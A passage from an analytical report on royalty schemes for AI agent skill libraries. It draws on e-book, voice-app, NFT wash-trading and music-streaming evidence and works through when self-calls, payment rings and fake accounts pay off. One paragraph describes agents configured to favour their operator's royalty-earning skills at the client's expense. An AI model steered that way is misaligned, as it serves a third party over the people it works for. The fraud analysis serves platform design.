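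Contributions rose when Infosys introduced the reward and fell when the company weakened it, which is stronger evidence that the reward caused the change than a rise alone would be. Some of the original rise probably came from the site being new. After the cut, contributions continued at about three-quarters of their earlier rate, which suggests that the money had a limited effect, though some rewards remained.

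The improvement in quality is harder to explain because Infosys tightened the ratings and reduced the cash at the same time, and also appointed people in each team to collect useful material. Any of these changes could have helped. The evidence for the improvement comes from what users said, not from tests of the items. A later assessment, *What Cost Knowledge Management?*, concludes that such programmes can give worthwhile returns over a long period, but only if managers keep modifying and maintaining them.

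### Kindle Unlimited's change from borrows to pages

Kindle Unlimited is Amazon's subscription service for e-books. For $9.99 a month, a reader can borrow from a large library. Self-published authors can enter their books if they sell the electronic edition only through Amazon, which sets aside a fund for them each month. In July 2015 Amazon changed what it counted when dividing the fund. The books already in the library stayed the same, so the change is unusually informative about how a payment rule affects the value of existing work.

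Until then, authors received a fee for every reader who got past 10% of the book, and the fee was the same for a pamphlet and a long novel (Fortune, 2015). The Billfold's *Amazon Pays Kindle Unlimited Authors $1.33 For Every Book Read* (2015) puts the fee at $1.33 in the spring of that year. At that rate, a book priced at $0.99 earned its author more when someone borrowed it than when someone bought it. A book priced at $3.99 could earn up to $2.79 from a sale, about twice the fee for a borrow.

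Overland's *Welcome to the jungle* (2015) reports that some authors responded by offering ten-page stories, which qualified for the fee almost as soon as a reader opened them. This is the e-book equivalent of splitting one skill into five, and it shows that at least some creators will reshape their work to fit the unit of payment.

From July, Amazon paid for each page the first time a customer read it. Amazon said in its announcement, reproduced in BroadwayWorld's *Amazon Kindle announces the new policy*, that authors had asked for payments that better matched the length of books and how much of them customers read. Dodecahedron Books' *Thoughts on Kindle Unlimited, V2* (2015) gives the first month's rate as 0.578 cents per page. The table compares what one complete reading earned at that rate with the earlier $1.33.

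| Length of book | Paid per borrow | Paid per page |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages | $1.33 | $0.06 |
| 100 pages | $1.33 | $0.58 |
| 230 pages | $1.33 | $1.33 |
| 1,000 pages | $1.33 | $5.78 |

The ten-page story lost about 96% of its income per reader. A long book earned more only if people kept reading. If a reader stopped at page 150 of a 1,000-page novel, its author got $1.33 under the old rule and $0.87 under the new one.

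Amazon counted pages at standard font and spacing settings, so authors could not earn more by enlarging the type. A page counted only if the reader stayed on it long enough to read it. The Verge Today's *Amazon kindle royalties based on pages read not downloaded copies* describes both safeguards and adds that pictures and charts counted towards the total. Standard settings don't stop authors from padding the text with unnecessary sentences.

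Writers disagreed about the result, largely depending on the kind of work they wrote. Konrath (2015), an established thriller writer, concluded that short works had lost market value and that good novels would earn more. He made $2,892 in July from one novel, and Overland reports that he attributed its success under the new rule to readers finishing it. The Authors Guild's *Kindle Unlimited Royalty Pool Will Be Paid Per Page Starting July 1* warned beforehand that the change could slash the earnings of whole classes of authors. After the first payments, a self-published author wrote in *Rethinking Amazon’s pay-per-page system* (Washington Independent Review of Books) that the programme was a success for most Amazon authors, based on his own results and those of others he had followed.

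All this is good evidence that the rule moved income from short books to long ones, but weaker evidence about what people went on to write. The authors who gained in July had written their books under other rules, and none of these accounts includes a count of new titles by length before and after the change. Dodecahedron Books thought the incentive to write longer works was obvious, and it probably was, but its own novels of 1,000 pages or more existed before the change.

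Paying by the page could improve quality in one respect, because a book that readers abandon earns less. But the number of pages read doesn't measure how much a book helps its readers. If someone finds the answer they need on page 12 of a manual and stops reading, the author earns seven cents. Paying for each call to a skill has the same flaw, because a skill that solves a problem on its first call earns less than one that needs several attempts.

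### Amazon's rewards for voice apps

Amazon also paid people who built apps for Alexa, its voice assistant. Amazon calls these apps skills, but they let people play a quiz or hear a recipe by talking to a device, whereas the skills in a skill library serve agents. The Alexa Developer Rewards programme began in 2017 and paid the makers of popular apps every month.

Amazon based the payments on "customer engagement", but its help page for developers gives no formula or rate. Developers of qualifying apps learned the amount by email in the middle of the following month. Amazon's *Alexa Developer Rewards Expands to Australia, and New Zealand* (2020) lists eight eligible categories, including games, children's apps, health and productivity, and advises developers to earn more by improving their apps and publishing new ones. It says the programme had by then paid millions of dollars to developers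 in more than 20 countries.

The Verge's *Amazon will stop paying developers for making Alexa skills* reports that many developers made no money from the programme, while a small number reported earning thousands of dollars a month, at least at the start. Amazon began cutting the payments in 2020 because the skills were not bringing in significant revenue, and in April 2024 it told participants that the programme would end that June. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Stop Paying Developers to Create Apps For Alexa* (2024) calls the rewards a key part of Amazon's effort to build a flourishing app store.

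By then there were more than 160,000 apps, and Amazon said that the rewards had "run their course", according to ChannelNews' *Amazon To Stop Paying Alexa App Developers*. Split evenly among 160,000 apps, each million dollars of rewards would be $6.25 per app. The rewards may not explain why there were so many apps, because developers had other reasons to join a popular new platform, and Amazon also gave them free credit on its cloud computing service. Thurrott's *Amazon Will Stop Paying Developers Building Alexa Apps in June* notes that Amazon ended the rewards and the credit together, so what happened afterwards can't show the effect of either one alone.

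The total number of apps also doesn't show how many people used them or whether they worked well. Revenue is more informative. Developers could earn thousands of dollars a month from apps that kept customers engaged, and Amazon could still find that the apps together brought in too little to justify the payments. A skill library that pays royalties from its own budget, instead of from callers' fees, runs the same risk.

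### Reuse without pay

People also share and reuse a great deal without payment for use. *Code Reuse in Open Source Software* (Haefliger, von Krogh and Spaeth, 2008) found extensive code reuse in all six open-source projects it studied. Open-source licences let anyone reuse code without paying its author.

IBM later ran an internal programme called Community Source, which applied open-source methods inside the company. In a qualitative case study, *Impact of Internal Open Source Development on Reuse*, Vitharana, King and Chapman (2010) found that the programme helped reuse by letting people take part in developing what they reused. The study didn't compare IBM with a similar company that paid instead, so it can't show which approach works better. At Infosys, according to one manager, groups already in the habit of sharing ignored the incentives and contributed at least as much as the rest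 of the company combined.

The company schemes tested only small sums, so their results don't show that money in general has little effect. GTE's $25 added little to a programmer's salary, whereas Kindle Unlimited could pay enough to live on. Isegoria's *Amazon's Kindle Unlimited is a boon for some authors* quotes a magazine report that Amazon paid authors more than $220 million in one year and that the most-read could receive bonuses of up to $25,000 a month. With that much money at stake, authors compared rates down to a tenth of a cent and published their monthly results.

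Skill royalties are currently much closer to GTE's bonus, or below it. Kindle Unlimited's $220 million a year is more than $18 million a month, over 240 times the list-price total for all the agent services that AgentMarketIndex tracks. At today's volumes, a royalty is unlikely to persuade many people to write a difficult skill, but it may still attract people who can produce many easy ones, because they need little from each.

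### Differences when the callers are agents

Infosys's experience is probably the most relevant to shared AI skills, where its problems would probably be worse. Its reviewers could not keep up with 2,400 items in a year, even though writing up a case study took an employee some effort. A language model can turn a finished conversation into a skill in minutes, and unpaid creators have already added thousands to one registry in a single day. A library that paid for each published skill would have to expect far more submissions than people could check. It could not rely on peer ratings either, if Infosys employees rated each other's work generously even though they were identifiable and had managers.

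*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) examines one book platform as AI-written titles fill its catalogue. Revenue per book fell even among books with no detected AI text, so the decline was not only due to many poor sellers lowering the average. Those books also lost market share. The study is observational and compares genres that differ in many ways, so AI books may not account for the whole decline. If skills follow the same path, a royalty that looks adequate when a library opens could soon be too small to support a careful creator, even if the rate per call never changes.

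Hewlett-Packard had a growing library that nobody searched, which should be less of a problem with agents. Its programmers had to find a component, understand it and trust a stranger's work, and they often preferred to write their own. An agent can search in seconds and has no such attachment to its own code. It may still choose badly among near-duplicates, so adding more skills does not guarantee that agents will use the best ones.

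IBM graded the components in its library by completeness and defect rate. The grades tended to rise with use, because each use could expose a hidden fault that someone then fixed. Skills could easily lose this advantage of company libraries, because an agent that hits a fault in a skill may work around it and finish the job without telling the creator. More calls would then bring more royalties without improving the skill, unless the library arranged for agents to report failures.

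Both Amazon programmes depended on people's limited time. A reader can get through only so many pages in a month, which limits what an honest customer can add to an author's count. Software can call a skill day and night, and it has already played songs to nobody on music streaming services. Amazon's rule of paying only for the first reading of each page offers some protection. But the same rule for skills would pay only for each caller's first call, which is close to charging for an install and leaves repeat use unpaid.

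Amazon could also see every use, because readers opened the books in Amazon's own software and voice requests went through Alexa. The exclusivity rule kept the same e-book from being sold elsewhere. A library of hosted skills can have the same control, so the Amazon evidence applies mainly to hosted skills. Users of text skills could often use a free copy instead, and creators would lose income in a way that Kindle authors mostly did not.

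None of these programmes varied its payments at random, so their effects are hard to separate from those of a new website, a popular device or a determined manager. A skill library could do better with little effort by randomly assigning new creators to different royalty rates for six months. It could then compare how many skills each group publishes, which tasks those skills cover and how often they fail on a fixed set of test jobs.

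## Setting a fee per call, and when calling one's own skill pays

A library that pays creators a set amount for each call must choose where the money comes from. That choice largely determines whether creators can profit by calling their own skills, called self-use. The evidence here comes from agent payments in general and from blockchain markets.

### Who pays for the call

The caller can pay the creator, with the platform keeping a share. This gives callers a reason to stop using a skill that doesn't help them, and the platform never pays out more than it collects. Alternatively, the platform can pay from its own budget, as Amazon did for Alexa apps. Callers then pay nothing, so they have no reason to limit their use. A platform can also combine the two, for example by adding 30 cents to every dollar callers pay.

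Archway, a blockchain network, pays the people who write programs for it whenever someone calls those programs, much like a skill royalty. According to Archway's *Rewards overview*, a creator can add a flat fee to each call and also gets half of the "gas" fee that the caller pays the network for computing. The network also issues new tokens and gives some of them to creators. The new tokens dilute the existing ones, so everyone who holds the currency bears the cost.

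### The condition for profitable self-use

Suppose a creator opens a second account and uses it to call their own skill. The account pays the fee f. The platform keeps a share t and passes the rest to the creator, who has therefore lost t × f. Each call also has a running cost g for computing and payment processing. In return, the creator may collect a subsidy s from the platform and a side benefit b from a higher call count, such as a better place in search results. Self-use pays when

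s + b > t × f + g.

If a call has a fee of $0.01, a platform cut of 15% and a running cost of $0.001, the creator loses $0.0015 to the platform and $0.001 in running costs on each self-call, or $0.0025 in total. Without a subsidy or side benefit, the creator loses $2,500 on a million self-calls. If the platform adds a match of $0.003 to each paid call, the creator instead makes $0.0005 per self-call, or $500 per million.

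| Scheme | Cost of a self-call | Subsidy | Result of a million self-calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% cut, no match | $0.0025 | $0 | −$2,500 |
| 15% cut, $0.003 match | $0.0025 | $0.003 | +$500 |
| 1% cut, no match | $0.0011 | $0 | −$1,100 |
| 1% cut, $0.003 match | $0.0011 | $0.003 | +$1,900 |
| Free calls, platform pays $0.003 | $0.001 | $0.003 | +$2,000 |

In the last row the caller pays no fee, so the platform takes no cut. Any royalty above the running cost then makes calling one's own skill profitable, and the platform needs limits or checks to prevent it.

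The running cost in the example is realistic. x402 is a protocol that lets software pay for a single web request in a dollar-linked digital currency. Coinbase's *CDP Facilitator* describes a service that processes these payments for sellers, free for the first 1,000 transactions a month and $0.001 each after that. Sellers can also combine thousands of small payments into one transaction, which brings the processing cost per call close to zero. This helps honest sellers of cheap skills, but it also makes self-calls cheaper. A creator who runs the skill's server can also save on computing by returning an empty answer to their own calls.

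A small percentage cut does little to deter wash trades, in which the same party is on both sides. *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges* (2021) examined two exchanges that charged 0.3% per trade. Traders there made $159 million of wash trades and paid only about $478,000 in fees.

Creators who set their own prices can also choose the price that makes self-use most profitable. If the match is a fixed $0.003 per call, they will lower the fee. At a fee of $0.001 and a 15% cut, each self-call makes $0.00185, nearly four times as much as at one cent. If the match is a percentage m of the fee, they will raise the fee instead. When m exceeds the cut t, self-use is profitable at any fee above g / (m − t). With a 30% match and a 15% cut, this threshold is about two-thirds of a cent, and a self-call priced at $1 makes almost 15 cents.

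### Subsidies that exceed the cost

Traders on LooksRare, a marketplace for NFTs (digital tokens that represent ownership of items such as pictures), faced a similar calculation. Each day, LooksRare divided a shared pool of its own currency among traders in proportion to their trading volume. *A Game of NFTs* (2022) estimated the profit from wash trading as this reward minus marketplace and transaction fees, which is the condition above without b. Wash trades made up 85% of LooksRare's trading volume. Almost 80% of the wash-trading operations that claimed rewards made money, and those that did gained more than $1 million on average.

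OpenSea paid no such reward, and wash trades made up only 0.5% of its volume. The marketplaces differed in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. Rarible also paid rewards, and wash trading there was usually profitable, but it made up only 2.6% of volume. The average gain was much smaller, at about $31,000. LooksRare later raised its fees and limited the daily rewards, but *Non-fungible token transactions* (2022) found signs that many traders still exploited them.

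Archway limits its subsidy so that creators can't profit from calling their own programs. Waisanen (2023), in *Archway Economics*, warns that if creators got all their fees back, an attacker could call their own programs endlessly and halt the network. The network therefore destroys half of each gas fee and gives the other half to the program's creator. It then adds new tokens worth at most the half it destroyed, so a creator can never get back more gas than they spent.

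How much creators get back from calling their own programs depends on how busy the network is. In one of Waisanen's examples, callers spend 90 units of currency on gas in a six-second period. Creators receive 45 units from the fees and 4.755 in new tokens, or about 55% of what callers spent. But when the network is less than about 3.5% full, the new tokens are enough to refund the whole fee. Self-calls are then free, so any small side benefit makes them worthwhile. Archway also plans to give bonuses to the most successful programs. If it measured success by calls, creators could compete for a bonus at no cost during quiet periods.

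Olas, a network for AI agents and the code they are built from, has a more generous match. When people donate to an agent, the network divides the money among the owners of the agent's code. According to Olas' *Tokenomics*, the network adds newly issued tokens if the donor or the agent's owner has locked up enough of its currency. In *Autonolas Tokenomics v1*, Moscatiello, Minarsch and Galindo expect the ability to "trigger significant boosts with small donations" to attract donors.

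That feature would also encourage self-dealing. Someone who owned all the code in an agent could donate to it, get the donation back and keep the new tokens. The cost of locking up currency doesn't rise with each donation, so frequent donors can spread it over many donations. An annual limit on new tokens caps the total loss but doesn't make any single self-donation unprofitable. Olas has suspended claims for these rewards and gives no reason.

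### Self-calls as advertising

Even without a subsidy, calling one's own skill can be profitable if the higher call count attracts real customers. Suppose a creator spends $25 on 10,000 self-calls under the 15% cut, and the better ranking brings 5,000 real calls. Each real call earns the creator $0.0075 after the platform's cut and running costs, so the creator collects $37.50, for a net profit of $12.50.

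At these prices, self-use pays if every three self-calls bring more than one real call. With a 1% cut, self-calls are cheaper and real calls earn more, so one real call for every eight self-calls is enough. Each additional self-call usually helps less as the count grows, since moving from page ten of the search results to page one matters more than slightly extending a lead at the top. A creator would therefore stop when the next self-call costs more than it brings in. If competitors also call their own skills, everyone has to buy more calls just to keep their place.

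This is why the same scheme can be safe as a source of income but unsafe as a ranking signal. A creator loses $0.0025 on each self-call, but the calls also raise the skill's count and so bring in money from customers who mistake that count for popularity. The platform has little financial reason to object, because it collects $15 in cuts from the 10,000 self-calls and another $7.50 from the customers they attract.

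Coinbase's Bazaar, a catalogue of services that agents can pay for through x402, creates side benefits of this kind. *Get discovered (Bazaar)* says that a service must complete one paid call to be listed and is removed after 30 days without a payment. One self-call a month would keep an unused service listed. *Discover services (Bazaar)* says that search results depend partly on recent call volume and the number of different payers, along with relevance and description quality.

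AgentMarketIndex's December figures work out to an average of about 33 calls a month for services with measured use. With 1,000 free transactions a month, a seller could call its own service enough to reach 30 times that average without paying any processing fees. Counting different payers instead of calls makes this harder, since a thousand calls from one account count as one payer, but the seller can open more accounts.

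NFT traders also tried to profit from false popularity, with mixed results. On three marketplaces without token rewards, *A Game of NFTs* found 4,126 cases in which wash traders later sold the item to someone else. They made money after fees in just over half of these cases. *The Dark Side of NFTs* (2023) found that most wash traders lost little or made a profit from such resales. An NFT trader has to find one buyer willing to overpay, whereas the creator of a skill can profit from thousands of small purchases by agents that never check how the skill got its ranking.

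A platform can reduce the side benefit while still paying creators the same fee for every call, including calls from unknown accounts. *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies* (2025) proposes ranking services by the reputation of the accounts that pay them instead of by payment volume. A thousand payments from unknown accounts could count for less in the ranking than a few from established ones.

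### Rings and other people's money

Creators can also call one another's skills. Suppose ten creators form a ring, and each makes 100,000 calls, spread evenly across the others' skills. Together they pay $10,000 in fees and get $8,500 back. The platform keeps $1,500 and running costs are another $1,000, so each member loses $250. The loss per call is $0.0025, the same as for self-use, and so is the condition for making a profit. The advantage of a ring is that every skill appears to have outside customers.

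The members don't need $10,000 to start, because they can spend the returning fees again. Each call uses up only $0.0025, so $100 covers about 40,000 calls, compared with 10,000 if the money changed hands only once. At a 1% cut, it would cover about 90,000. The members need to balance their calls or settle up privately, or some will subsidise the others. They also gain more if their skills do different jobs, because competing skills would push one another down the rankings.

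*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces a real flow of this kind among x402 payments. A group of wallets funded by a common source made 31.6 million payments to one recipient, which took in $415,765 and returned 98.34% of it to that source. The remaining $6,917 works out to about $0.0002 per payment. The paper doesn't claim that this was deliberate inflation, since a company managing its customers' wallets could produce the same pattern. But the case shows how little it can cost to generate a large number of payments.

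The group's cost was so low partly because the companies that process x402 payments covered the transaction fees to encourage use. Ling, Zhou and colleagues give two estimates of the fees for all the payments they studied, $355,583 and $142,996. The group's proportional share would be about $82,000 or $33,000, several times what it lost. The researchers also report that payments fell sharply when the largest processor began charging a fee per payment.

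An employee who publishes a skill and calls it through a company account at their employer's expense doesn't pay the fee themselves. They receive $0.0085 per call after a 15% cut, or $0.0075 if they also cover the running cost. An agent's operator can profit in the same way when a client pays for the agent's calls and the operator earns royalties from some of the skills. The operator could do this without faking anything, by setting the agent to prefer those skills or to call them more often than necessary.

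A larger platform cut does little to prevent this, since even at 50% the creator would still make $0.004 per call after running costs. The client or employer has to prevent it by limiting what the agent can spend and checking who owns the skills it uses. Free credits for new users create the same problem for the platform. A creator can open accounts, spend the credits on their own skill and turn each dollar of credit into 85 cents of cash, less running costs.

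### How high to set the fee and the cut

The fee has to cover the creator's running costs and stay below what the caller would spend without the skill. A $0.01 fee is far below the upper limit that Tham and colleagues estimated for skills that call websites. Processing costs limit how low the fee can go, since a cost of $0.001 takes 10% of a $0.01 fee and all of a $0.001 fee.

A higher fee makes each self-call more expensive, which discourages creators from calling their own skills to collect a fixed subsidy. At two cents and a 15% cut, a self-call costs $0.004, more than a fixed match of $0.003. But a higher fee also makes each real customer worth more, which increases the reward for using self-calls to climb the rankings. At ten cents, one real call for every five self-calls makes self-calling profitable, compared with one for every three at one cent.

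A larger cut deters both, but honest creators also pay it on every call, which makes it an expensive way to stop self-use if self-use is rare. In the advertising example, where two self-calls bring one real call, the platform would have to raise its cut from 15% to just over 23% to make self-use unprofitable. A creator with a million genuine one-cent calls would then lose about $830 of their $8,500 income. Creators might raise their prices to compensate, which would turn some callers away.

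Creators who pay to use their own skill lose whatever part of the fee goes to others. At Unbrowse, the platform takes about 10% of an install fee, and maintenance and possibly a reserve take about another 20%. On a $0.005 install, a sole contributor who doesn't share in the maintenance payment gets $0.0035 back and loses $0.0015. Someone credited with a tenth of the skill gets back $0.00035, so they would lose most of the fee unless the other contributors joined in. Tham and colleagues have not analysed how well their payment rule withstands contributors who use many identities.

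Waisanen notes that creators might write needlessly complicated programs to use more gas and collect larger rebates, and offers the flat fee as a simpler way to earn money. A skill royalty based on how many tokens the model uses would likewise pay more for long instructions than for short ones that work equally well.

A platform that wants to subsidise creators can avoid losing money to self-use by keeping the match no larger than its own cut. With a one-cent fee and a 15% cut, the match can be up to $0.0015 per call. At that maximum, honest creators would receive the full cent, and creators who call their own skills would still lose the running cost of $0.001 per call. But this match also reduces the cost of 10,000 self-calls from $25 to $10, so a platform that offers it should not rank skills by number of calls.

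## Dividing a fixed pool of money among creators

A subscription library charges each user a flat fee for unlimited calls to any skill. Extra calls are free, so a per-call fee no longer discourages creators from calling their own skills. The library keeps part of the fees and divides the rest, the pool, among creators. The amount a creator earns from a call depends on the rule for dividing the pool.

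The evidence comes from music streaming and mathematical models of it. Streaming services pass on an estimated 65–70% of their revenue to artists, according to *The Shapley index for music streaming platforms* (2024). The models can be applied to AI skills fairly easily, because their only inputs are who used whose work and how often.

### Four division rules

*Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms* (Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues, 2025) compares four rules for dividing the pool. In the formulas below, each of n users pays a fee of 1, and creators together receive a fraction α of all fees. User i makes x_ij calls to creator j's skills and X_i calls in total.

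Pro-rata division, which Ghosh and colleagues call GlobalProp, puts all the money together and shares it in proportion to all calls:

pay_j = αn × (Σᵢ x_ij) / (Σᵢ X_i).

Per-user division, or UserProp, splits each user's fee among only the creators that this user called, in proportion to the calls:

pay_j = Σᵢ α × x_ij / X_i.

UserEq also keeps each user's fee separate but splits it equally. If user i called K_i different creators, each of them gets

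α / K_i

from that user, whether they received one call or a thousand. *The Shapley index* studies the same rule under a name taken from the Shapley value, a measure of how much each member of a group contributes.

ScaledUserProp is Ghosh and colleagues' own proposal. The platform takes a larger cut from light users than from heavy ones, then divides what is left of each fee as UserProp does:

pay_j = Σᵢ min(γ × X_i, 1) × x_ij / X_i.

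Here γ is a rate per call, which the platform sets so that total payments equal αn. Each call earns γ until the user's whole fee has gone to creators, after which more calls only split the same fee into smaller pieces. If no user makes more than 1/α times the average number of calls, payments are the same as under pro-rata division.

### One account that makes 10,000 calls

Suppose 1,000 users each pay $10 a month and make 100 calls, and 70% of the fees go to creators. The pool is $7,000 for 100,000 calls, or seven cents per call. A cheat publishes a skill that nobody else uses, opens one $10 account and uses it to call the skill 10,000 times. Fees rise to $10,010, the pool to $7,007 and the number of calls to 110,000.

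Under pro-rata division, the cheat has 10,000 of the 110,000 calls, or one eleventh. One eleventh of $7,007 is $637.

Under UserProp, the cheat can receive only the creators' share of the fake account's own fee, which is 70% of $10, or $7. UserEq gives the same result because the account called only one creator's skills.

Under ScaledUserProp, the fake account's whole $10 goes to creators, in this case the cheat, because the account makes so many calls. The other $6,997 of the pool must come from the 1,000 honest users, or $6.997 each. Each honest user makes 100 calls, so the rate is just under seven cents per call. At that rate the fake account's calls would be worth about $700, which confirms that the $10 limit applies.

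| Rule | Cheat receives | Cheat's profit after the $10 fee | Change for honest creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalProp (pro-rata) | $637 | +$627 | −$630 |
| UserProp (per-user) | $7 | −$3 | $0 |
| UserEq | $7 | −$3 | $0 |
| ScaledUserProp | $10 | $0 | −$3 |

Under pro-rata division, the cheat can profit with far fewer than 10,000 calls. At about seven cents per call, 143 calls cover the $10 fee, and that is only 43% more calls than an ordinary user makes.

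### What each rule guards against

Ghosh and colleagues define four kinds of resistance to manipulation:

- A rule is fraud-proof if adding fake accounts never raises the income of any group of creators by more than the fees those accounts pay.
- It is bribery-proof if changing what existing users call never raises a group's income by more than one fee for each user who changes.
- It is Sybil-proof if creators can't gain by splitting into several identities or merging into one, as long as each user makes the same number of calls to the group as before.
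- It is strongly Sybil-proof if this holds even when the calls come from different users, provided the totals stay the same.

They add two standards of fairness. Engagement monotonicity means that a creator who gains calls while no other creator does never loses income. Pigou-Dalton consistency, named after two economists who studied inequality, means that a creator never earns less because the same number of calls to their skills is spread more evenly across users.

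| Property | GlobalProp | UserProp | UserEq | ScaledUserProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud-proof | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bribery-proof | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sybil-proof | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Strongly Sybil-proof | Yes | No | No | No |
| Engagement monotone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pigou-Dalton consistent | Yes | No | Yes | No |

UserProp and UserEq resist fraud because a creator's income is the sum of what each user would bring if that user were the only one. A new account adds its own share of a fee to the pool and leaves every other payment unchanged, so nobody can gain more than α from it. Under pro-rata division, a new account also changes how the library divides everyone else's fees, which is the source of the $630 in the example.

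UserEq's weakness matters a great deal for skills, which take little effort to split. If a user calls skills from five creators, each creator receives $1.40 of the $7. A creator who splits one procedure into five skills under five names would count as five of nine creators and receive $3.89. UserEq would also pay the creator of a skill that an agent tries once as much as the creator of a skill it uses all month.

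Ghosh and colleagues prove that pro-rata division is the only strongly Sybil-proof rule that treats all creators alike. If it doesn't matter which users the calls come from, a creator's income can depend only on their own calls, everyone's total calls and the number of users. Splitting one creator into several must not change their combined income, so income must be proportional to calls. A creator with all the calls must get the whole pool, which sets the rate per call. A library therefore can't have both strong Sybil-proofness and protection against fake accounts.

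These definitions compare a cheat's gain with a full subscription fee, but cheating can cost less than that. Many creators will already subscribe for their own work. Under UserProp, a creator who makes 100 genuine calls to other people's skills and adds 9,900 calls to their own gets back $6.93 of the $7 that would have gone to others. The rule still counts as bribery-proof because the gain is below the $10 fee. A friend who already subscribes might also accept $2 to leave an agent calling a skill overnight. Per-user division limits the damage to $7 per account but doesn't prevent it.

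The definitions also leave out side benefits of cheating, such as a better search ranking. Because the cheat breaks even under ScaledUserProp, any side benefit makes it profitable. Under UserProp, the side benefits would have to be worth more than $3 per fake account.

### Finding the creators who profit from fake accounts

A platform with pro-rata division might hope to catch cheats afterwards. Ghosh and colleagues ask how hard it would be to find them from the record of calls alone. A user with very many calls isn't suspicious in itself, so they look for creators whose income depends heavily on a few users. They define a group's potentially suspicious profit as

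(income with all users) − (income without the users in V) − (fees paid by the users in V),

where V is whichever set of users makes the result largest. In the example, removing the fake account would cost the cheat $637 and save a $10 fee, so the suspicious profit is $627.

The platform then looks for the group of at most k creators with the largest suspicious profit. It considers groups because a cheat can spread fake calls across many skills so that each skill looks harmless on its own. It limits their size because a large enough group would include honest creators with devoted users.

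Ghosh and colleagues prove that this search is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is both exact and fast on every case. Their proof starts from a network problem already known to be hard. Dots on the left are joined by lines to dots on the right, and the problem is to decide whether one can choose many dots on the left that together connect to only a few on the right. If the left-hand dots are users, the right-hand dots are creators and the lines are calls, this becomes a search for many users whose calls all go to a few creators. A method that always found the most suspicious group would therefore solve the network problem too.

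The theorem is about finding the exact answer in the hardest cases. Sorting users by number of calls would reveal the single account in the example, and platforms also have payment details and network addresses, which the model leaves out. But the theorem implies that, as far as anyone knows, no quick check of calls alone can catch every cheat who spreads them carefully. Under UserProp, no group ever has a positive suspicious profit, so this detection problem does not arise.

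### Unequal pay for the same call

In the example, UserProp pays seven cents for each call by an honest user and $0.0007 for each call by the fake account. This hundredfold difference makes the fraud unprofitable, but creators would also earn only $0.0007 per call from an honest user who made 10,000 calls.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that no fraud-proof rule can limit how unequal creators' pay per use becomes. They measure this inequality as the ratio of the highest pay per use to the lowest. A rule that keeps the ratio below a fixed limit, however high, is neither fraud-proof nor bribery-proof. Their proof uses two creators, one of whom has so few calls that, under the limit, they receive at most a quarter of the fees. One new account then calls that creator so often that, under the same limit, they must receive at least three quarters. With enough users, this increase is far more than the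 new account's fee. So a library can't promise creators roughly equal pay per call and also make fake accounts unprofitable through its division rule alone.

The rules still differ in how unequal pay becomes in practice. Ghosh and colleagues first tested them on artificial data with 10,000 users and 1,000 artists. Each user listened to between 1 and 100 randomly chosen artists, about once each on average, and they repeated the test 100 times. They then tested the rules on the Music Listening Histories Dataset, which has 27 billion listening events from about 583,000 users and 439,000 artists. In both tests, they compared the best-paid and worst-paid artists' income per stream with what they would earn per stream under pro-rata division.

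On the real data, ScaledUserProp came closest to equal pay and UserEq was furthest from it. ScaledUserProp clearly reduced the pay per stream of the top 100 artists even when over 90% of fees went to artists. It raised the pay per stream of the bottom 100 only gradually as the artists' share of fees fell. The artists paid most per stream tended to have occasional listeners, while those paid least tended to have avid ones. The artificial data had no such pattern, because its users chose artists at random. The gaps there were much smaller, and UserProp and UserEq gave nearly the same results.

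These tests measured how equal the payments were and didn't simulate any attacks. "Fair" here means equal pay per stream, which favours rules close to pro-rata division. Someone who thinks a user's money should go to the creators that user chose would rank the rules differently.

### The dispute in music streaming

The music business has argued for years over pro-rata and per-user division, mainly because heavy and light users pay the same fee. Equal fees would have a stronger effect on how money is divided among skills. Suppose that in a month 900 people make 10 calls each, and 100 companies each make 10,000 calls through agents. Each person or company pays $10, and the two groups use different skills.

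| Rule | Pay for a light user's call | Pay for a heavy user's call | Total for skills that light users call | Total for skills that heavy users call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalProp (pro-rata) | $0.0069 | $0.0069 | $62 | $6,938 |
| UserProp (per-user) | $0.70 | $0.0007 | $6,300 | $700 |
| ScaledUserProp | $0.67 | $0.0010 | $6,000 | $1,000 |

Under pro-rata division, light users contribute $6,300 to the pool and the skills they use receive 1% of it. ScaledUserProp gives nearly the same result as UserProp here. ScaledUserProp moves towards equal pay only when heavy users aren't too far above the average.

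Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero (2023), in *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms*, favour per-user division. They argue that any group of artists should receive at least the money from users who play only that group's music, because otherwise the group would do better to leave and start its own service. Per-user division always meets this condition, but pro-rata division sometimes doesn't. In the example, the creators who serve light users could leave and collect $6,300 instead of $62. They accept that pro-rata division made sense when services lacked the technology to divide each subscriber's fee separately, but services now have that technology.

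Alaei, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Revenue-Sharing Allocation Strategies for Two-Sided Media Platforms*, also consider who would stay on a platform, but view pro-rata division more favourably. They show that artists with mostly heavy listeners earn more under pro-rata division, and that both the platform and artists can prefer it. If heavy listeners all want one very popular artist, a platform with per-user division might not be profitable. In the skills example, heavy users' calls earn their creators $700 under UserProp. If the companies would pay those creators one cent per call directly, the same million calls would earn them $10,000, so they too would have a reason to leave.

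Meyn and colleagues used data from 3,326 people to estimate that a switch to per-user division would move nearly €170 million a year at Spotify, mostly from mainstream to niche genres, according to Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero. Haampland and colleagues studied 427 million streams on a French platform and found that per-user division matched payments better to listeners' choices and reduced the dominance of superstars. Both studies apply a new rule to past listening, so they don't show how artists or listeners would react to it. Lei modeled two artists who choose how good their music is and found that pro-rata division can be both more efficient and fairer than per-user division.

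Practice is moving slowly towards per-user division. The streaming service Deezer wants to pay all its royalties this way by the end of 2027 and says it already pays about a third of them this way (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer veut changer la façon dont les artistes sont payés*). The major record companies haven't confirmed the timetable, and Deezer has been trying to persuade rights holders for nearly ten years. Its chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, considers the per-user model fairer overall (Schlinger, 2026, *Deezer-CEO will bis Ende 2027 auf User Centric umstellen können*). There are also compromises between the two rules. *New methods to compensate artists in music streaming platforms* (Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero, 2025) derives several families of rules and connects them to royalty models that Spotify and Deezer have recently introduced.

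### A defence of pro-rata division

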